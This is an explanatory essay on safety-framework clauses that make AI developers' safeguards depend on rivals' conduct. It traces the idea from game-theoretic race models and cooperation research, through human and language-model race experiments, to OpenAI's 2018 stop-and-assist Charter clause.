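# Safety Commitments That Depend on Competitors, from Early AI Race Analyses to Frontier Safety Frameworks

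## What safety frameworks promise and why rivals' conduct matters

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 a dozen or so AI companies have published safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. Several include a competitor-dependent clause, which makes the company's safeguards, delays or pauses depend on what its rivals do. Researchers who modelled AI races from 2013 onwards had argued that developers would hold back for safety only if each could trust the others to do the same. A clause about rivals might help to build that trust, but it might also allow each developer to match the least careful company in the field.

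METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea of a safety framework to a 2023 proposal by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The first company framework appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more later did the same. By December 2025, twelve frameworks had been published.

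The core of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. In the OpenAI framework in force in December 2025, for example, a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is measured against what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches this threshold until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such promises if-then commitments, because the developer promises to take a certain measure if a model can do a certain thing. In 2025 these commitments led several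 developers to apply stronger safeguards as a precaution when they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

Safeguards are the measures that lower the risk. Some protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. Others limit what users can get out of the model by training it to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, watching accounts for misuse, and restricting access. Filters use extra computing power, monitoring can get in the way of legitimate research, and testing takes time. Halting deployment or development would set a company back the most. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies write these conditions themselves and can change them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with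 it, but lets the developer choose the thresholds.

The "if" in such a promise concerns the developer's own model, but rivals' conduct matters for two reasons. First, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Second, the delay may provide very little protection if someone else already offers an equally dangerous model with hardly any safeguards, because a would-be attacker can use that model instead.

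### Two developers and two payoff tables

A simple game helps show how much each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between being careful and being fast without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented; higher is better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
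| **A fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best when both are careful. A fast developer facing a careful one gains customers and a lead but has to live with a more dangerous technology, so its payoff is 3. The careful one lives with the same danger and also loses the lead. Game theorists often call this a stag hunt, after a fable from Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). The other name, assurance game, comes from the "assurance problem" that the economist Amartya Sen described in 1967, in which players want to cooperate and lack only the confidence that everyone else will (Hammond 2008, *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*).

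The game has two stable outcomes, both careful and both fast, because in either one neither developer gains by switching alone. A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that B is careful. If A is careful, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4*p*. If A is fast, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, for an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is therefore at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least two thirds. If A thinks B is equally likely to be careful or fast, it expects 2 from being careful and 2.5 from being fast, so it will go fast even though both developers would much prefer that both be careful.

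More rivals make this harder. In Sen's version, cooperating is the best reply only if every other player cooperates. Suppose A faces five rivals, a single fast rival does as much damage as B does in the table, and each rival is careful independently with the same probability. That probability has to reach about 92 percent before being careful is A's better choice, because the chance that all five are careful is 0.92 to the fifth power, or roughly two thirds.

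Now raise the 3 to 5. Perhaps the market rewards the leader more richly, or the developers worry less about the danger.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A fast** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B is careful, A gets 5 by going fast and 4 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so they get 2 each when they could have had 4. Trust doesn't help, because even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would still do better by going fast.

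It is debatable which table is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ from company to company. The 0 may be too low, since a reputation for safety can win a company customers, partnerships and staff, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Both tables also treat the developers as level, but position in the race seems to matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player race game with human subjects, and its main finding is that falling behind drove players towards unsafe development.

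### What a conditional promise changes

A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a certain way if others act in a certain way. Suppose A and B each promise to be careful if and only if the other is, and each believes the other and can see what the other does.

That solves most of the problem in the assurance game. Neither developer has to stay careful alone, so the payoff of 0 and the two-thirds threshold no longer apply. Neither has a motive to cheat, because cheating would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. Even an announcement may be enough. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that announcing "stag" in a stag hunt is self-committing, since a hunter whose partner believes the announcement does best to follow through. With the payoffs used here, though, a developer that intends to go fast still prefers a careful rival (3 rather than 2), so it too would announce that it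 was going to be careful, and a wary rival will therefore want more than the announcement.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise by one side doesn't produce cooperation. If A promises to be careful whatever happens, B can get 5 by going fast. However, *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that mutual cooperation can become stable when each side commits to cooperate on condition that the other does too. B can then no longer get 5 by going fast while A is careful. It gets 4 if it keeps its promise and 2 if it withdraws it, because A would then go fast as well.

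Promises to cooperate help only while they bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who gets help first has no reason to return it. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists physical constraints, binding contracts, sunk costs, repeated dealings and reputation as ways to make a commitment credible. In the race model of *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), pledges take effect only if all parties agree, and a player who then breaks a pledge can lose speed as a penalty. A voluntary framework has no such penalty and relies mostly on reputation and on the same companies facing each other again with every new model.

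Conditional promises still have a weakness even when developers believe each other. If two developers each promise to be careful if the other is, both can go fast without breaking their promises. The promises protect whichever developer becomes careful first, but one of them still has to go first, or both have to agree to start being careful once they have exchanged promises.

### Matching, loosening and marginal risk

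The promise to be careful "if, and only if" the rival is careful has two halves, and a company can adopt one without the other. The "if" half corresponds to a matching clause, which obliges a developer to hold back or raise its safeguards when rivals do. For example, a developer might promise to delay a model for as long as its main rivals delay theirs. The "only if" half corresponds to a loosening clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards when rivals' are weaker. For example, a developer might reserve the right to drop a requirement if a rival releases a comparable model without meeting it.

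The two halves of the promise affect a rival's incentives differently. A's matching clause assures B that care will bring 4 rather than 0, which is all B needs in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, B may still hope to go fast and collect 5. A loosening clause could deter this, because B would have to expect A to speed up in reply and leave both with 2. Loosening clauses therefore don't necessarily undermine cooperation. A framework that firmly promises safeguards, except when rivals have dropped theirs, has nearly the same structure as the full conditional promise. Its effect depends heavily on how firm the promise is, and on whether rivals know about the exception, would suffer from its use, and could get the developer's safeguards back by restoring their own.

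The usual defence of loosening safety commitments rests on the difference between absolute risk, the chance of severe harm from a developer's model whatever other developers do, and marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the risk that other developers' models already create. Suppose a poorly guarded model has an absolute risk of 1 in 100 per year of helping somebody carry out a mass-casualty attack. If a rival model that is just as capable and as poorly guarded is already out, most of the people who would misuse the first can use the second, so the new release might add only 1 in 1,000. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download, arguing that a release adds minimal risk if it merely replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. Williams and colleagues grant the intuition that a company may well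 ask why it should spend time and money on measures that do not make the world appreciably safer.

Marginal measures of risk depend heavily on whether the baseline is fixed. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, which will not change, but a baseline that includes rivals' latest models shifts as they release new ones. If ten developers in turn each add 1 in 1,000 to the risk, and each counts earlier releases as part of the background, the total rises by 1 in 100 even though no single decision looked reckless. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can hide such a rise in absolute risk, and Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also doubt that a second poorly guarded model always adds little harm when the first is freely available. Accidents such as bad health advice probably increase with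 the number of people who use such models, so a second model would add to them. They observe that other industries rarely measure risk this way, and that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### Six questions about any clause

The wording of these commitments varies considerably between companies and years, and a clause that sounds like restraint can work as an exemption. The same six questions apply to all of them.

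1. Which way does it move safeguards? A clause may loosen, match, or do both depending on what rivals do. Permission to loosen is also weaker than a promise to match, because "may" leaves rivals guessing.

2. What triggers it? The trigger could be one rival or all the leading ones, a finished release or a forecast of one. Where a single rival is enough, the least responsible company in effect sets the standard for everybody with such a clause. Williams and colleagues fear that one defector could then start a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their safeguards in turn to avoid falling behind.

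3. Who checks the trigger? If the developer does, it is judging a case in which it has a commercial stake, and on poor information. To loosen safely it would have to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards really are weaker, and that lowering its own would add little risk. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and they find it difficult enough to say whether their own models have crossed a line.

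4. Is there a floor? A fixed minimum holds whatever happens elsewhere. A rule such as "always somewhat better than the rival" sounds like a floor, but it sinks when the rival sinks.

5. Must the developer make its use public? Rivals cannot respond to a change they do not know about, and outsiders cannot dispute the grounds for it.

6. Does it give rivals a reason to be more careful? The rival has to gain more from being careful, relative to going fast, than it would have gained without the clause. A believable promise to wait while rivals wait meets that condition. Permission to drop a filter because a rival lacks one probably doesn't: the rival loses little when the filter goes, and may even welcome the company.

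## 2013 to 2022: research on races and mutual restraint

Researchers raised the questions about triggers, checks and rivals' incentives before any safety framework existed. From 2013, a small number of them worked out why developers might cut safeguards in a race and what would let them hold back together. They wrote mostly about hypothetical teams because companies had made hardly any such commitments yet.

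### A race that recklessness can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

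The race has two other parameters. The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skill matters relative to skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, which matters little when capabilities range from 0 to 10 but a great deal when they range from 0 to 0.5. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity therefore ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

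In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against that, it runs an extra risk of ε in the races that it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n* if there are *n* teams. Gain and loss balance when

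*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at total safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each team settles at a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams the level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

Both teams in the two-team race would prefer that they both stay at total safety, where each would still win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5, twice the 0.25 they get at the lower level. But a team that went down to 0.8 while its rival stayed at 1 would win 68 percent of the races and expect 0.54. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which each team chooses from a range of safety levels instead of between two options. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reduce their precautions little by little in response to one another, until no team gains by reducing them further.

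### Knowing how close the rival is

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a weak team takes risks to make up for its weakness, while a strong team can be careful. Disasters therefore happen mostly in races where every team is weak.

Suppose that everyone's capability is public. The most capable team always wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore hold back from overtaking only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader has to keep its safety level down to 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

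Setting *µ* to 2 in the formulas for the three cases gives these chances of disaster:

| | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams are ignorant of capabilities. The other two information cases can switch order in safety when skill counts for little and enmity is low. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, because a larger field then makes the winner less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

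In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable their rivals are. This is a problem for clauses that take effect when a rival's model reaches some level of ability, because they oblige developers to find out how close their rivals are. However, the finding about close races covers only knowledge of capability. The teams in the model can't make promises, so nothing they learn about each other could reassure them. Armstrong and colleagues noticed that keeping capabilities secret may reduce the danger but also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. They recommended merging teams where possible and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also suggested considering agreements that would keep every team from skimping on safety.

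The race model has a finish line and a single winner, which fits frontier developers badly. They release one AI system after another, and a company in third place can also cause harm. But the temptation to skimp on precautions doesn't require a finish line, only that being ahead is valuable and that precautions slow a developer down.

### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Six years later, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, moved the discussion from abstract teams to companies with customers and regulators. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They defined responsible development as keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would consider tolerable, with good enough evidence that the risk is that low. This takes money and time, and sometimes means delaying or abandoning a product.

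Companies in most industries accept the costs of safety because unsafe products lose customers, attract lawsuits or break regulations. Askell and colleagues argue that all three pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is, and developers themselves find it hard to measure. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Askell and colleagues think regulation and liability set a fairly high minimum standard for drug companies, which is why those companies don't usually race to the bottom on safety despite having plenty to gain from reaching the market early.

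Where those pressures are weak, competition can create a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. After a race to the bottom, the companies rank roughly as they did before, but every product is riskier. In the worst case, the companies cut safety so far that winning is barely worth it.

Askell and colleagues do not want every collective action problem solved. A price war is one for the companies in it, but it benefits customers. They use "cooperation" to mean only that each company maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing over everything else. They also admit that their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. Studies of other industries often find that late entrants do better, since they can learn from the pioneer's research and face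 less uncertainty about the market. If that were true of AI, companies would have less reason to race.

To find out what makes cooperation more likely, they compare the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting, much as in the calculation of the two-thirds threshold for the assurance game. They identify five factors: trust, which they define as a company's confidence that the other will cooperate, and the four payoffs. In the assurance game, being careful together paid 4, being careful alone 0, going fast alone 3 and going fast together 2. Raising either payoff for being careful by one point, or lowering either payoff for going fast by one point, reduces the confidence a developer needs from 67 percent to 50 percent.

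| Factor | Meaning | Change in payoff | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival seems more likely to be careful | None | Still 67%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Being careful together pays more | 4 to 5 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Going fast alone pays less | 3 to 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Going fast together is worse | 2 to 1 | 50% |

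The factors affect each other. A fine for cutting corners makes it less attractive for one company to rush while the other is careful, and gives each more reason to expect care from the other. A close race has the opposite effect, because a small head start is worth more and both companies know it. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's promise in its 2018 Charter to stop competing in certain circumstances as an attempt to deal with close races. Disagreement about the danger also makes mutual restraint harder, since a cautious company will expect a less worried rival to press ahead.

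"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" recommends four strategies. The first is to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that safety problems are negligible or that companies' interests conflict more than they do, because hostile talk about a race can help cause one. The second is joint research on shared problems, within the limits of antitrust law. The third is for developers to open more of their work to oversight. The fourth is to reward developers that meet high standards and penalize those that don't. Rewards could include early access to the newest computing hardware, and penalties could range from public criticism to legal sanctions.

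Trust depends most on the third strategy. A company can raise its rivals' confidence only by giving them evidence, so without regulation, companies must be able to show one another that they are following the norms they profess. Askell and colleagues suggest publishing the principles behind decisions, explaining individual releases, admitting visitors to the lab and paying outsiders to find flaws. They don't ask for full openness, which could expose private data or help people misuse a system. They also favour opening up in stages, with each side responding to the other, so that neither risks much at any step. They warn that some parties have cited the difficulty of monitoring others as a reason not to accept strict rules on autonomous weapons.

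The paper describes incentives but doesn't measure them. It treats whether AI development will produce a collective action problem at all as an open question. It also concedes that "cooperate" and "defect" are crude labels. A company may invest slightly less in safety than it should, or neglect safety without intending to, and if an agreement is vague, rivals may be unable to tell whether the company has broken it.

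### Why the promise has to be conditional

Better information can't solve every problem of this kind. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and seven colleagues at DeepMind distinguish failures of information from failures of commitment, which arise when people can't make credible promises or threats. The prisoner's dilemma is purely a failure of commitment, since both players already know all the payoffs.

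In that game, an unconditional promise to be careful fails because the rival can gain by going fast while the developer stays careful. A conditional promise removes that gain, so being careful becomes the rival's better option and the rival doesn't have to promise anything in return.

However, the promise works only if the developer making it can, before it acts, observe the rival's choice or tie its own choice to it. The developer must also be unable to back out once the rival has been careful, whereas Hume's farmer could back out after getting help. This second requirement is easy to overlook in a competitor-dependent clause. The rival needs to believe both that the developer will speed up if others do and that it will stay careful when it has the chance to get ahead.

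Dafoe and his co-authors point out that conditional commitments are hard to make alone, probably because they bind the maker to a whole pattern of behaviour. An unconditional commitment can be as simple as a step that is hard to reverse, as when a large firm adopts a technical standard and others follow. Dafoe and his co-authors suspect that most conditional commitments are multilateral. A contract, for example, binds nobody until all the parties consent.

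Separate promises can sometimes have the same effect. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states pledge to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same pledge. A state can therefore sign early without any risk of acting alone. A frontier developer could similarly promise to adopt certain safeguards as soon as a given number of its main rivals had promised the same. That way, no developer would have to be careful first.

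The parties still need a commitment device to hold them to their promises. It can be soft, such as a penalty that makes breaking a promise less attractive, or hard, such as a mechanism that makes breaking it impossible. A published safety framework is at the soft end because it relies mostly on reputation.

### Pledges that bind only when everyone signs

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by The Anh Han and three colleagues, adds a multilateral commitment and penalties to a model of a race. Two developers race for about 100 rounds. In each round, a developer can move one step forward safely at a cost of 1, or 1.5 steps unsafely at no cost. The developers share a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish receives a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A developer that has been unsafe may suffer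 a setback and lose everything.

Since the prize is so large, the outcome depends mainly on speed and the probability of a setback. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn more per round if their chance of avoiding a setback is above 1/1.5, which means a risk below about 33 percent. But an unsafe developer also beats a safe one outright, so unsafe development spreads even at higher risks, up to 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, the developers would be better off if everyone were safe but tend to end up unsafe.

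"Tend to" here refers to the share of time that a strategy dominates in the long run. Han's team calculated this using evolutionary game theory rather than by simulating particular companies. In their model, a population of 100 players copy the strategies of more successful players and occasionally try another at random.

They first looked at punishment without pledges, where a player could slow down any rival that had been unsafe. When punishing set the punisher back 0.3 of a step per round and the target a full step, players became safe even at many risk levels below 33 percent, where they would have earned more by being unsafe. The researchers call this over-regulation. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the target, a good deal of unsafe development remained in the middle range, where safety was most needed.

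In the next version of the model, players could pledge before the race to be safe. The pledge took effect only if both agreed, and only a player that broke it could be punished. Players had five strategies. They could refuse to pledge and be safe, refuse and be unsafe, pledge and cheat, pledge and keep their word without punishing cheats, or pledge, keep their word and punish cheats. Players using the last strategy were unsafe whenever the other side refused to pledge.

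At low risk, players who openly refused to pledge and went fast came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, players who pledged and punished cheats dominated, and at higher risks, players who were safe without pledging did. Unsafe development in the middle range became rarer than under punishment alone, and the over-regulation at low risk disappeared. Cheats appeared when punishing others greatly reduced the punisher's own payoff. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the penalty, although halving the penalty weakened the effect in the middle range.

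*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), a review of this line of work, reports that prior agreements also led to more cooperation than punishment alone in simpler games. For this to happen, the compensation for breaking an agreement had to be large enough to drive out fake signatories, and the cost of arranging the agreement had to be small enough compared with the benefit of cooperation.

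The strategy that did best in the lower middle range closely resembles a safety framework with both a matching and a loosening clause. Players who follow it take care when a competitor promises to do the same and move fast otherwise. Unlike the frameworks, it also includes a penalty for cheating.

The low-risk result carries over poorly to frontier AI because, in the model, a risk-taker that suffers a setback loses its winnings and nobody else is hurt. "Better for everyone" therefore means better for the two developers, and by that standard a 30 percent chance of disaster is acceptable if taking the risk speeds up development enough. If a disaster can kill people outside the race, being unsafe is good for everyone over a smaller range of risks, perhaps none, and much of what the model treats as over-regulation would be sensible caution. The case for pledges backed by penalties doesn't depend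 on harm being confined to the risk-taker, but it does depend on two other generous assumptions, that there are only two developers and that each can see whether the other has cheated.

### People and language models in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han later tested a similar race with human players. They analysed the choices of 338 people, who played in pairs online. Safe development again moved a player one step and unsafe development 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 points but could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

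In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, but 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. People in all three groups still often chose unsafe development. The researchers had planned to test whether players would be safer with a maximum of 90 percent than with one of 60 percent, and whether people who disliked gambling would play more safely. They found no significant effect of either.

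The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of playing unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This pattern held in every version of the analysis that included the rival's move. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less certain. In the fullest analysis, it was barely statistically significant when the researchers controlled for players' first moves (p = 0.048) and not significant when they didn't (p = 0.113). They had not planned any of these tests in advance, and they warn against interpreting the results as cause and effect.

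In August 2026 a larger group, including both researchers, published a comparison with language models. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with each model playing against itself. They compared 60 sequences of moves per model with 340 from the human players. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was as follows:

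| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano was close to humans on this measure but played differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, and the rival's previous move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more. The researchers sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the humans, whereas 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

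Other races had three to five players and used the two OpenAI models. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players increased. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. There were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and the payoffs changed along with the number of players, so these results are not enough to determine whether having more competitors is more dangerous.

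The table is not a ranking of the companies, because a model's play is not evidence of how its maker decides when to release a product. Changing a few words in the prompt could also greatly change how a model played. Describing the imaginary company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. In a detailed comprehension test, a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

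The human results are more relevant, because people run AI companies and they also watch their rivals. The results support the idea that one side's carelessness makes the other side more likely to be careless. But the participants were strangers playing for small stakes, with no board, regulator or reputation to think of, and their risk-taking could hurt only themselves. No one in either experiment could make a pledge, so the central claim of the earlier theory, that a believable conditional promise would keep both sides careful, remains untested in this game.

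### What a working arrangement would need

None of these researchers designed a complete arrangement for frontier developers, but their work implies fairly demanding conditions for one. Developers would need a definition of careful conduct precise enough for a rival to recognise a breach, and a way to check each other's conduct, preferably without finding out exactly how close the race is. Safety frameworks may make that difficult, since a developer that announces stronger safeguards because a model has crossed a capability threshold also reveals how capable the model is.

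An independent inspector could help by seeing both and reporting only whether the developer had kept its promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* discusses technical methods with a similar purpose, which let others use information for one narrow task while the owner keeps the rest private. Checking also need not be constant. Han describes models in which players watch a partner closely until it has cooperated for some time, then check only occasionally. When checking is costly, these players do better than those who inspect every move.

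Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of industry self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them, while Responsible Care is a chemical industry programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions. If that is the reason, a purely voluntary arrangement among AI developers would be at a disadvantage.

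The arrangement would also need a rule for when it starts, such as a minimum number of participants, and a way to restore cooperation after a breach. Developers will make mistakes and misread each other. If each one responds to every apparent lapse by loosening its own safeguards, a single misunderstanding could end the arrangement, which is why Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness.

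Finally, the companies have to expect to deal with each other again. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could remove that expectation by making the race more like a game played once. A developer that expected its next model to put it years ahead would have much less reason to care how its rivals might respond.

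## 2018: OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Before most of this research appeared, OpenAI made a promise about the last stage of an AI race. The promise is in its Charter, a short statement of principles that dates from April 2018, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and the Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". People often call this the stop-and-assist clause.

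OpenAI's stated reason is a fear that late AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Armstrong and colleagues had modelled such a race five years earlier. In the version where everyone's capability is public, a leader with a hostile rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay in front. If that rival stands down and there are no others, the leader can be as careful as it likes. The Charter also describes something close to zero enmity, the case in the model where a team doesn't mind who wins and so has nothing to gain by cutting precautions. OpenAI says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve the same outcome.

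However, the Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. The Charter therefore commits OpenAI to keep competing until the clause applies.

### What the wording leaves open

OpenAI said it would settle the specifics in "case-by-case agreements" and gave only an example of a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is a forecast, so the clause could apply well before anyone has built AGI. That makes sense, because help with safety is worth much less once the race is over. But the Charter doesn't specify whose forecast counts, or what happens if OpenAI and the other project can't agree on terms.

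The meaning of "success" is also unclear. If it means building AGI at all, several projects could each have a 60 percent chance within two years, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to assist. If it means building AGI first, five equally matched projects could have at most a 20 percent chance each. None of them would then meet the suggested condition, even if AGI were certain to arrive within two years.

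"Before we do" also has two readings. It could mean that the other project gets close to AGI before OpenAI gets close, in which case two evenly matched competitors would never trigger the clause. Or it could mean that the other project gets close before OpenAI has built AGI, in which case a project level with OpenAI, or even slightly behind, might qualify. The second, broader reading fits the stated reason better, since time for precautions is shortest when competitors are nearly tied.

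The Charter gives no test for whether a project is "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". OpenAI wrote the clause five years before the first company safety framework, so it had no published thresholds to cite, and it has not added any to the Charter since. A strict reader could require a project to share OpenAI's mission, while a lenient one might accept any developer with a serious safety programme.

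The Charter doesn't specify what stopping or assisting would involve. OpenAI might stop training its most capable models but keep selling older ones, or it might close its commercial business. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees, academics and nonprofit groups, suggests that OpenAI could offer another developer its computing power, staff and intellectual property. These sacrifices are very different, so a rival would need to know which to expect to judge what the promise is worth.

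### What a rival could expect from it

The clause can only move OpenAI towards restraint, and it does not permit OpenAI to weaken its safeguards. It also requires more than a promise to match a rival's restraint would, because OpenAI would have to stop competing. But it sets no minimum standard for safeguards, so OpenAI could comply fully with poor ones until another project qualified.

OpenAI also decides when its promise to stop competing applies. It would have to estimate how close a rival is to AGI, probably without seeing the rival's unreleased models, and then judge whether the rival is careful enough. Either judgement could lose OpenAI its place in the industry, so it has a motive to judge the rival further from AGI or less careful than the rival really is. The phrase "case-by-case agreements" implies that the rival would have a say over terms, but it doesn't give the rival or anyone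 else a way to make OpenAI start negotiating. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to publish its assessments, so a rival might never learn that OpenAI had considered and rejected it.

The clause could still benefit a careful rival. Under the payoffs of the assurance game, if OpenAI goes fast until the clause applies, a rival that also goes fast gets 2. A careful rival gets 0 if it falls behind, but if it gets close to AGI first, OpenAI stops and helps, which might be worth 5. Being careful is then the better choice if the rival has more than a 40 percent chance of getting close to AGI first despite its precautions. If the rival thinks OpenAI is only 50 percent likely to keep its promise, that threshold rises to 80 percent.

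The clause binds OpenAI only when a "safety-conscious" project is ahead. If a reckless project takes the lead, which is the more dangerous case, OpenAI may keep racing. The clause also doesn't penalize a reckless project for racing or reward it for slowing down. OpenAI dealt with less careful rivals separately in 2025, in a clause on marginal risk, while Anthropic's commitment of February 2026 covers the case where Anthropic itself is in the lead.

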